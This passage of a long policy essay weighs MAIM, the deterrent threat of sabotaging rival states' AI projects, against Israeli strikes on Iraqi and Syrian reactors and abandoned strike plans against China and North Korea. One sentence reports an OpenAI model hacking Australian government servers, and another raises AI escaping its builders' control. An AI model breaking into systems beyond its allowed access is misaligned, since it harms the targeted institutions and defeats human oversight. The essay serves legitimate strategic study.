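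Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with seven features that made MAD work. Under MAD, for example, each side could tell who had attacked it and could count on enough of its own weapons surviving to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja object to the comparison because MAIM relies on what they call pre-emption, not retaliation. The saboteur acts before its rival has a superintelligence to attack with, so it has no first strike to survive. Sabotaging a training run also harms its owner even if nobody finds out who did it.

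Hendrycks and Khoja's objection succeeds on both points, but it conflicts with another part of their case. They want to use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. That warning fails if the rival thinks the sabotage was an accident. The sabotage therefore has to be recognisable, which means the saboteur has to worry about retaliation after all.

### Halting a project or having it sabotaged

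Even an attack that is certain to come deters a state only if it would leave the state worse off than stopping would, which is Abecassis's sixth condition. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that MAIM could meet this condition. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argued that halting a project leaves a state essentially as badly off as suffering a MAIM attack, since it loses the programme either way, and so it might as well continue and risk the attack.

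This makes k, the damage beyond the setback to the project, zero in the defector's calculation. Racing is then worth G(1 − πd), which is never negative. If a strike is certain and removes 90 per cent of a gain of 100, the state keeps 10 by racing and gets nothing by stopping, so it races.

The objection is weaker when the red line is narrow. A state that gives up only fully automated research keeps its data centres, their income from ordinary AI, and any money it has not yet spent on the forbidden project. If it provokes a strike instead, it may lose the data centres and that income. Suppose a strike is certain and would remove 90 per cent of the gain from the forbidden project. The threat then works as long as the ordinary business at risk is worth more than 10 per cent of that gain. If sabotage would remove only 30 per cent, the ordinary business must be worth more than 70 per cent. The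 objection by Rehman and colleagues therefore holds for sabotage that merely delays a project, but probably not for sabotage that cripples it.

Hendrycks and Khoja make part of this argument when they propose tying threats to especially risky methods, which would give a rival a reason to choose safer ones. But their main reply is that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. A determined racer would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research. It would also reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings, and other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps".

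This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to buy time and learn about a rival, but it gives up much of the original claim that no power would dare to try for dominance. It also postpones the hardest decision, whether to go to war, until after the racing state has built its defences. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think it would come to that, because they doubt that a state would race at all costs if it expected such a response. Their view depends on confidence that rivals could and would respond this way, which their critics lack.

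Of the seven conditions, MAIM comes closest to meeting the last, that the target responds to costs and benefits. Abecassis thinks cautious leaders might abandon a project with a high chance of failure even if the gamble looked favourable on average. But fear of losing the race could make the same leaders reckless. If private companies do the work, their government may also let them continue for fear that interfering would hurt its chances. A rival state would then have to use threats to persuade that government to restrain companies it wants to succeed.

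### Whether the race or the threat is to blame

Rehman and colleagues also feared that MAIM would make war more likely, and wrote that it could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity, and neither would know when the decisive moment had arrived. Whoever finished first might be able to prevent the other's attack, so both would have a reason to hurry.

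Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the danger of early strikes to the AI race itself. Governments that can see little of a rival's work and fear a sudden breakthrough will be tempted to strike early, even without a doctrine that calls for it. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' best models. On this view, agreed escalation ladders and inspections make an existing danger easier to manage.

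The reply is sound if the forecast is right, because a threat that exists anyway is safer when both sides understand it. Mazarr rejects the forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others, and he expects many of its discoveries to take years to become usable advantages. If he is right, no single moment would force a rival to strike, and governments that announced their readiness to attack would be adding a new danger to the race. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay held the opposite view, that if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability. The evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind shows that AI is speeding up some of the work, but it does not establish whether one country could pull far ahead.

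Under Mazarr's own plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would hide, disperse and defend those projects so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage conflict. Both plans reverse MAIM's advice to leave projects vulnerable. Resilience makes sense if the main danger is that frightened governments will attack each other, but if it is that a system will escape its builders' control, the same defences would protect the project that other countries most needed to stop.

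### Why no state has openly enforced the line

No government appears to have publicly threatened to attack a rival's laboratories for automating their research. Abecassis asked in 2025 why states had not gone beyond export controls, and the question remains open. Some states may have done so secretly. A company might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure, or recognise it and keep quiet.

Strictly speaking, MAIM has not yet failed a test, since neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind says it has taken humans out of its research. But MAIM's supporters also wanted governments to start saying which projects they would not tolerate, and the United States and China have so far announced only talks. Alarming incidents have not obviously changed this. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. In *US v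 China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the commentator Cory Alpert saw the incident as a reason for the two countries to agree on guard rails.

Mazarr's explanation, in early 2026, was that neither government seemed to think the way MAIM assumes. American officials believed they were ahead and could stay there. Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. In terms of the punisher's rule, both governments assigned a low value to V, the harm they expected from a rival's AI. Delaney adds that China may expect to catch up quickly or steal what it needs, and that many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. These beliefs can change, and Kavukcuoglu gave his interview months after Mazarr wrote.

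Waiting makes it harder for any government to enforce the line later. AI's share of the research has grown in steps, like the child wading into the water in Schelling's example, and rivals have let each step pass. A government that objected to the next one would have to explain why it was worse than the others.

Delaney nevertheless takes the possibility of enforcement seriously, using the case of an American lead. He sees a 70 per cent chance that Chinese leaders would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to strip China of nearly all its power. If they did, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these personal estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The first two alone give 42 per cent, so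 Delaney thinks damaging sabotage is considerably more likely than sabotage that makes the United States back down.

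## Two reactors bombed, in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Delaney's percentages are about leaders who have never had to make such a decision, but Israeli leaders have made a similar one twice, when they bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Both were counterproliferation strikes, meaning preventive attacks on another state's programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each time, Israel acted alone and attacked before the reactor had started up. Memoirs and declassified papers now show much of what Israeli and American officials believed when they were deciding.

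### Seven years of other methods

Around the end of 1974, Iraq began negotiating with France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight nuclear weapons a year. France refused to sell that model and in 1975 offered a research reactor, which became known as Osirak, that produced plutonium less efficiently. The French government wanted a secure supply of oil after the Arab embargo of 1973–74, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Iraq was offering good terms. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, whatever its official purpose.

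Israelis had reason to believe him. Iraq had never signed an armistice with Israel after the war of 1948–49, notes Peter Ford, an American fighter pilot who interviewed Israeli policymakers, in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005). In 1980 an Iraqi newspaper quoted the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, assuring Iranians that the reactor threatened only "the Zionist enemy". Intelligence estimates of how long Iraq might need to get a bomb ranged from a year or two to ten years, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*.

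Israeli ministers and ambassadors spoke to the French government about the reactor repeatedly between 1975 and 1981. In 1977 they asked it to supply Caramel, a new fuel with too little enriched uranium for a bomb, and French officials answered that the fuel was untested and that Iraq had ordered something else. The Israelis also approached Italy, West Germany and the Shah's Iran. They asked the United States to press France, but in July 1980 President Carter said he would not impose his views on other nuclear powers.

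The French had taken secret precautions, such as irradiating the uranium in advance, which makes it much harder to handle. They told the Americans, but it is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis. If no one did, the precautions could not have reassured them.

Meanwhile, somebody was attacking the project covertly. In April 1979, explosions at a French plant damaged the reactor's cores just before delivery. In June 1980, an Egyptian engineer working for Iraq was found murdered in his Paris hotel room, and two months later bombs went off at an Italian supplier. Ford cautions that some of these attacks may not have been Israel's work. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, attributes the 1979 sabotage and a 1980 assassination to Israel in an essay available from Shafaq News, *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

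Iranian jets bombed the site next, on 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq had invaded Iran. They did only limited damage and left the reactor standing. The raid also made the reactor harder to monitor, because Iraq then kept international inspectors out for several months, saying that the building was unsafe.

### A divided cabinet

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, had by then decided that only bombing would work. In October 1980 his cabinet voted ten to six to attack. Some ministers preferred further sabotage, and the heads of military intelligence and of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, urged him to call the raid off. Begin had also been defence minister since Ezer Weizman resigned from the post, and Ford thinks the cabinet heard less dissent as a result.

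The opponents had a reasonable case for waiting. In May 1981 François Mitterrand became president of France, and he was friendlier to Israel than his predecessors and keener to restrict nuclear exports. Amos Yadlin flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence. In *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, he counts among the risks of striking that the hostile regime might have fallen anyway, or that the great powers might have stopped the programme themselves. He also lists sanctions and all-out war.

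Begin was more worried about the fuel. He believed that once the reactor was running, bombing it would spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so Israel could no longer attack. That belief gave the cabinet a deadline, though a physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982 rejected the claim. Israel also had an election at the end of June, which Begin's party won, and many people suspected that he had timed the attack partly to impress voters.

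On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s, supported by F-15s, crossed Saudi Arabia without permission and destroyed the Iraqi reactor in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

### What the raid cost Israel

Iraq was fighting Iran and had no border with Israel, so it could do little in return. On 19 June all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for Resolution 487. The resolution condemned the attack, recognised Iraq's right to compensation and called on Israel to accept international inspection of its nuclear facilities, but it imposed no sanctions.

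The United States briefly went further, suspending delivery of more F-16s to Israel while lawyers considered whether the raid had broken American law, which allowed Israel to use the jets only in legitimate self-defence. Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) follows the Reagan administration's argument through declassified papers. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted a tough response. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, proposed condemning Israel harshly but would "draw the line on punishment". About a week after the raid, the national security adviser told Reagan that he did not have to decide whether Israel had violated the law, and deliveries resumed within months. When members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, refused to accept Israel's delegation in 1982, the Americans walked out in protest and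 stayed away until the following February.

After the raid, Begin's government announced that it would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction for use against Israelis. This became known as the Begin Doctrine, Israel's policy of denying its enemies nuclear weapons, by force if necessary.

### Whether Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb

Ehud Barak, a later Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to fifteen years, and Ford estimates at least five to ten. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Dan Reiter doubts that there was any substantial delay. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The estimates he collected of how much Osirak could have produced differ enormously, and the highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whom he considers the raid's ablest defender.

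| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqis, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israelis | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Reiter thinks Iraq would have struggled to produce even the lower amounts unnoticed. French technicians worked at the reactor every day. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, and would have used up fuel faster than research could explain. France could then have stopped supplying fuel. One former IAEA official argued that Iraq could have blocked inspections or cheated between them, but Reiter answers that the foreign technicians would still have been there.

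His other argument is that Saddam expanded Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, although Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes the increase as only tenfold. Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bound it not to acquire nuclear weapons, because Jafar persuaded Saddam that they could deceive inspectors more easily from inside the treaty.

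Some of Reiter's evidence comes from Iraqi scientists with reputations to protect, and a former weapons inspector accused one of them, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating his experiences. But Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, reached a similar conclusion from new Iraqi sources. She found that the attack set off a covert weapons programme but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. She found no real weapons programme before the raid, whereas Reiter accepts an account in which Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. If she is right, Israel did more to create the danger than Reiter supposes.

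In August 1981, weeks after the raid, the US State Department's intelligence branch wrote that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in getting a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

Tamsett defends the bombing because it forced Iraq onto that slower route. To enrich uranium, Iraq had to master an unfamiliar technology and buy equipment abroad, and it still had no bomb when the United States and its allies went to war with it in 1991. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier.

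This defence is hard to test because the 1991 war stopped Iraq's programme before anyone could see whether it would produce a bomb. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for a thousand more. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Then Saddam invaded Kuwait, for reasons unrelated to Osirak, and the war that followed brought in inspectors who were shocked by how far Iraq had got. A defender of the raid can say that it gained Israel ten years and that the war came in the tenth. A state that delays a rival's programme is hoping for an event like this, so the part luck played should not count against the raid.

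But Reiter thinks the raid did not delay an Iraqi bomb, because by 1991 Iraq's scientists had still not solved problems of weapon design that they would have faced with either plutonium or uranium. His alternative history assumes that the French and the inspectors would have prevented Iraq from using Osirak for a weapon, and a frustrated Saddam might then have started a secret programme anyway. Reiter accepts this but thinks Saddam would probably have started later than he did after the raid. The evidence that Iraq tried much harder after 1981 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it came closer to a bomb sooner than it otherwise would have. Begin's ministers had to guess d, the share of the harm that a strike averts, and scholars with the Iraqi records still disagree about whether it was above zero.

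### The same photographs, two decisions

Syria's reactor was much harder to find. American intelligence officials had noticed contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists that probably went back to 1997. By 2005 they knew a joint project was under way somewhere in the eastern desert. Satellite images then showed a large building near al-Kibar, close to the Euphrates, but a false roof and thin outer walls hid its shape.

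In the spring of 2007, the head of Mossad, Meir Dagan, went to Washington with photographs taken inside a building in Syria. Israeli agents had reportedly copied them from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna. The photographs showed a reactor of the same kind as North Korea's at Yongbyon, which makes plutonium for weapons. American analysts matched the windows and holes in the photographs to their satellite images of the building, according to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). No power lines ran from the building, so it was not there to make electricity.

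The two governments agreed that the building was a reactor but disagreed about what to do. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told President George W. Bush that he had high confidence that it was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had worked together on nuclear matters for years. He had medium confidence that North Koreans had helped to build it. He had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant to extract the plutonium or anything else such a programme would need.

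"Low confidence" reflected the limited physical evidence that the reactor was for weapons. At the 2008 briefing, officials said they had still believed that it was, and could see no other use for it. The phrase nevertheless influenced the decision. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), Hayden later said he had framed his findings to discourage a strike. American intelligence agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, and Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) describes them as unwilling to support another war based mainly on their own reports.

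Cheney, by then vice-president, wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. He argued that this would restore American deterrence and show that Washington was serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Daily Alert's summary of a 2012 interview with Elliott Abrams, who was a White House official in 2007. Bass (2015) records in *A Surprise Out of Zion?* that the defence secretary, the national security adviser and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, opposed a strike. Rice proposed telling the IAEA about the reactor, demanding inspections and a halt to the work, and going to the Security Council if Syria refused.

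Lewis found the outcome baffling, because the missing plant might have been somewhere else and the time to attack was before the reactor started. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011) take a similar view in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*. All three had worked in the Bush administration, and they recalled that in 1991 the world discovered how badly it had underestimated Saddam. In their experience, foolproof evidence usually arrives too late. Bush had to weigh the intelligence failure discovered in 1991 against a more recent one, which had led to a war that American soldiers were still fighting.

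Bush chose diplomacy in July and told Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, who replied that this was unacceptable. Olmert regarded a Syrian bomb as a threat to Israel's existence. Syria finished the cooling pipeline in early August, after which the reactor could have started operating at any moment. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007. American officials insisted that Israel had neither asked for nor received permission.

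### Silence after the attack

Israel did not announce the 2007 raid. Katz writes in *Israel's mission to destroy Syria's nuclear reactor* that Olmert and Cheney had discussed beforehand who would claim responsibility, with the understanding that the United States would keep quiet if Israel acted. American officials said nothing in public for seven months. They later explained that if the facts had come out quickly, Syria would have felt great pressure to retaliate, which might have led to a regional war.

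The silence worked because President Bashar al-Assad had his own reasons to keep it. He had denied having a reactor, so he could hardly retaliate for the loss of one. The Jerusalem Post's *An attack on a Syrian reactor*, an opinion piece, reports that Israel also sent him a private message through the Turkish leader Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, warning him not to try again and promising restraint if he made no fuss. Assad could have hurt Israel with his missiles and chemical weapons, but that would have invited a response from a country with a much stronger air force and a presumed nuclear arsenal, and he did not retaliate. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until March 2018, as Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2018) notes.

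The silence after the 2007 strike gave Syria time to blow up what was left of the building and bury it, which made the case against Syria harder to prove to anyone else. Members of Congress also complained that the administration had withheld information from them. The draft AI treaties would not allow such silence, since Article XII requires an attacker to publish a statement naming its targets. That rule would help other members judge whether an attack was justified. But it would also prevent the target's leader from pretending that nothing had happened, and that pretense may have kept the peace in 2007.

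### Why Syria did not follow Iraq

No evidence has emerged that Syria ever rebuilt its reactor. Abrams and his colleagues wrote that the raid had removed the threat for good, but Syria refused to let inspectors visit three other sites that the CIA suspected of links to al-Kibar. The civil war that began in 2011 then ruled out a new programme, and Islamic State, a jihadist group, later seized the area around the ruins. As in Iraq, a war shortened the period available for comparison, but Syria had four years of peace after the raid and seems not to have restarted its programme in that time.

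The most likely explanation is that Syria had much less to rebuild with. It had paid North Korea for a copy of a North Korean design, and the strike destroyed its only reactor before it had produced anything. Iraq had oil money, several hundred scientists of its own and a leader who had just learned that he could not prevent such a strike without a deterrent. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, warns that states with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond to a strike by intensifying their efforts. Iraq's capabilities were hardly advanced in 1981, but its own people could replace what it had lost, and Syria's apparently could not. A strike may set a country back for longer if it bought the project from abroad than if its own experts survive and want to continue.

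### Attacks without a deterrent threat

Both raids show that a government may use force to stop a dangerous technology even when its closest ally will not. In 2007 the United States had the same photographs as Israel and a far larger air force, but it had less at stake and more to lose from another Middle Eastern war. Because the danger fell mainly on Israel, it also had reason to act despite free-riding, in which states benefit from enforcement but leave others to carry it out. Abrams and his colleagues thought the raid, which required almost nothing of the United States, had made the whole world safer.

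The reactors were also easier targets than most that came later. Each programme depended on a single building that aircraft could reach and destroy, and neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate heavily. In the punisher's rule, e was therefore low and d, as far as Israel could tell beforehand, was high.

Neither attack followed a public ultimatum. Begin had told the American ambassador in 1980 that Israel might strike, and the ambassador told Carter, but the Reagan administration seems not to have known. The warnings that reached Iraq were vaguer, and it kept building. An Israeli official told a German newspaper in July 1980 that Israel could not sit idle until an Iraqi bomb fell, and American reporters speculated about an air strike. That month, Iraq's ambassador in Paris accused Israel of planning one.

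Syria got no specific warning, because a warning would have spoiled the attack. If Bush had demanded inspections, as Rice proposed, Assad would have learned that the reactor had been discovered while he still had time to load the fuel. Bombing the reactor once it was fueled could have poisoned the Euphrates, according to Hudson Institute's *Red Light, Green Light*. Deterrence works only if the target knows what will happen and when, but a preventive strike on a half-built project often works best if the target doesn't know. A government that expects to strike therefore has a reason to hide its intentions, even though revealing them might make the strike unnecessary.

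The United States made the clearest public threat in the Syrian case, and nobody enforced it. In October 2006 President Bush warned North Korea of serious consequences if it spread nuclear technology. The Syrian project was already well advanced by then, and North Korea and Syria continued it. When American officials revealed North Korea's part in April 2008, they said they hoped the disclosure would help their negotiators in the talks over North Korea's own nuclear programme.

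The Osirak raid may have made later Israeli threats more believable. The mild response abroad gave people a reason to expect another raid, since Israel had lost little more than a few months' deliveries of aircraft. The al-Kibar raid then showed that later Israeli leaders still followed the Begin Doctrine. Press, who thinks leaders judge threats by present power and interests, could reply that Israel's interests alone would have predicted both attacks. The two cases cannot settle that argument, because Israel had much the same interests each time.

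The two bombings show that a believable threat may achieve little. Syria, which borders Israel, began building the al-Kibar reactor in 2001, twenty years after Israel bombed Osirak. Its engineers put the reactor in a canyon, disguised its outline and left out the air defences and power lines that might have drawn attention. Assad probably expected Israel to bomb the reactor if it found out, and hoped it would not find out. If he thought discovery was 20 per cent likely, and an attack 90 per cent likely after discovery, the overall chance of an attack was 18 per cent, which a determined leader might accept.

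After the 1981 strike, Soviet intelligence officers taught Iraqi engineers how to disguise industrial sites and spread them out. Reiter observes that North Korea and Iran also dispersed and concealed their facilities. Ford concluded that the next preventive strike would delay a nuclear program less than the first, because its targets would be harder to find and better protected.

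## Programmes that rivals chose not to attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941, those on Osirak and al-Kibar. Fuhrmann's survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes about ten cases in which leaders seriously considered an attack but held back. Studying only the raids would therefore make governments seem readier to attack than they are.

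The best documented of these abandoned plans was American. Its target was China, which tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964.

### Kennedy's search for a partner

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the CIA director that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in President John F. Kennedy's mind. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be "intolerable" and mused about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. Bundy later dismissed such discussions as just talk, but declassified papers show that officials also made plans.

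In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary a list of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda and blockade to sabotage, air attack and a tactical nuclear weapon. In his covering note, General Curtis LeMay called open force unrealistic because China might sign under duress and then break its word, or might retaliate and widen the war. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in. In the punisher's rule, a Soviet partner would have lowered e, the chance of a major war.

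Kennedy had some reason to hope for Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union had stopped helping the programme, and the two communist governments were quarrelling. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, drafted a plan for joint steps that would begin with Soviet persuasion and end with American and Soviet aircraft bombing China. At a White House meeting in June, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, raised the idea of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities, as Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) recounts.

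Barber expected the Soviets to want something in return for their help against China. They objected to a planned NATO missile force that would give West Germany a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the force, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that America's allies were too deeply involved. Giving it up would have disappointed the European allies.

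In July 1963 Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a limited test ban. Kennedy also told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would take action against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had bombing in mind. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because countries without the bomb shouted the loudest. He could also hardly plot with Washington against another communist state, since a leak would have damaged Soviet standing among communists everywhere.

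Taiwan was more willing. Its Nationalist government had lost the mainland to Mao Zedong's communists in 1949 and hoped to return. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington and proposed commando raids on the nuclear sites, with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down. He wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba that he had approved. The two governments agreed to study the idea, but no raid followed.

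### Deciding that a Chinese bomb was tolerable

Meanwhile, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, concluded in an October 1963 report that a Chinese bomb would change very little militarily. Because American forces could devastate China and China could not reach the United States, he thought Chinese leaders were very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland came under serious attack. He worried more that China's neighbours would start to accommodate it, but thought American reassurance could prevent this. Kennedy probably never saw the report before his assassination that November.

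In April 1964 Robert Johnson finished a second study, on the attack itself. American bombers would need to fly a great many sorties, and officials could not be sure they had found every target. A successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

He thought an attack would be more acceptable abroad if governments first negotiated worldwide agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons and China then openly flouted them. But China would probably have tested a bomb before the negotiations ended. Supporters of an AI ban have the same problem, because a treaty that would make a strike look legitimate could take longer to negotiate than a determined developer needs to build the prohibited AI.

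On 15 September 1964, when a Chinese nuclear test appeared close, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test than launch an "unprovoked unilateral" attack. Johnson approved their recommendation the same day. It left open an attack if war with China broke out for other reasons, and called for approaching the Soviets again. Ten days later, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. When Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, brought up a strike that month, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut. Johnson was then campaigning as the candidate of peace for the November presidential election.

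The test showed that the planners had misjudged China's programme. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and wrongly believed that China had a plutonium reactor at Baotou. Robert Johnson had doubted that China could ever complete its uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. But the bomb contained uranium, and Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory batch in January, so the plant would have kept running even if saboteurs had destroyed Baotou.

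Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since a nuclear-armed China proved as cautious as the State Department had predicted. They are probably right about China, but in December 1964 George Rathjens, an American arms control official, argued that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the effect on other countries that might want the bomb. India tested a nuclear device ten years later, partly because it feared China. The decision not to attack avoided the risk of war with China, but it may have helped make India a nuclear power.

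### The same question from Moscow

In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river. China by then had hydrogen bombs, though few ways to deliver them. On 18 August, over lunch in Washington, the Soviet embassy official Boris Davydov asked William Stearman of the State Department what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Davydov suggested that such an attack would eliminate the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao. Stearman gave him no encouragement.

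President Richard Nixon had already told his advisers that letting the Soviet Union crush China would be against American interests. Helms, by now director of the CIA, told reporters later that month that the Soviets were asking other communist governments how they would react to a strike on China. In September a senior State Department official said publicly that a major war between the Soviet Union and China would deeply concern the United States. Nixon wanted better relations with China and visited Beijing in 1972.

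Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviets intended to attack. Fuhrmann thinks they seriously considered it, which makes this one of the few known cases of a government considering an attack on a state that already had nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and they agreed to new border talks but did not give up their bombs.

These two episodes are the closest precedents for rival powers agreeing to strike a third country, and both times the government that was asked declined. Other requests for help that Fuhrmann describes also failed.

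| Date | Government seeking help or consent | Government it approached | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | Soviet Union | China | Refused to discuss it |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | United States | China | Discouraged |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | United States | South Africa | No support |
| 1977 | Israel | Iran | Iraq | Not interested |
| 1981 | Libya | Iraq and Soviet Union | Israel | Little interest |

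India came closer to attacking in the 1980s. It wanted to work with Israel to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but India called off the raid at the last minute.

The United States and the Soviet Union both feared China's bomb, but at different times. Washington was most alarmed in 1963, when Khrushchev still hoped to repair relations with Beijing. By the time Moscow was most alarmed, in 1969, Nixon saw that he could gain from the Sino-Soviet quarrel. A joint strike on a country building prohibited AI would require two rivals to be alarmed at the same time and neither to value the country too highly as a counterweight to the other.

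### North Korea in 1994

The North Korean crisis began when international inspectors found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants and asked for special inspections. In response, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded spent fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon.

William Perry, the American defence secretary, had his staff prepare a plan to destroy the Yongbyon facilities with precision-guided weapons. He and Ashton Carter, another Pentagon official at the time, wrote in *The Washington Post* in 2002 that they had been confident they could do this without releasing radioactivity. They also wrote in the article, which Fuhrmann quotes, that they had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

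The difficulty was that a strike on Yongbyon might start a war. Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. In *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer reports two American estimates of the casualties. In May 1994 military leaders estimated that 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops would be killed or wounded in the first ninety days. General Gary Luck, who commanded the American forces in Korea, thought that a full-scale war could kill a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans. The estimates differ partly because the first left out civilians and covered only three months. Both assumed a full-scale war, and neither estimated how likely a strike was to start one.

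South Korean officials had considered raiding Yongbyon in 1991. By 1994 their president, Kim Young-sam, was more afraid of the war, and he later said he had told President Bill Clinton that he would not commit a single soldier to it. Perry preferred to begin with UN sanctions, backed by more American troops in case North Korea carried out its threat to treat sanctions as an act of war. On 16 June Clinton was deciding how many troops to send when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, had offered to freeze its nuclear programme.

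Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea stopped producing plutonium and remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its allies promised to supply fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The agreement kept the Yongbyon reactor shut for eight years, twice the lower estimate of how long bombing would have delayed China's programme. It collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium.

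North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. The UN imposed new sanctions after each test, but no country attacked. In June 2006, a few months before the first test, William Perry and Ashton Carter publicly urged the United States to destroy a North Korean long-range missile on its launch pad, but the Bush administration declined. An attack became more dangerous each year, because North Korea could eventually retaliate with nuclear weapons as well as artillery.

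### What the statistics add

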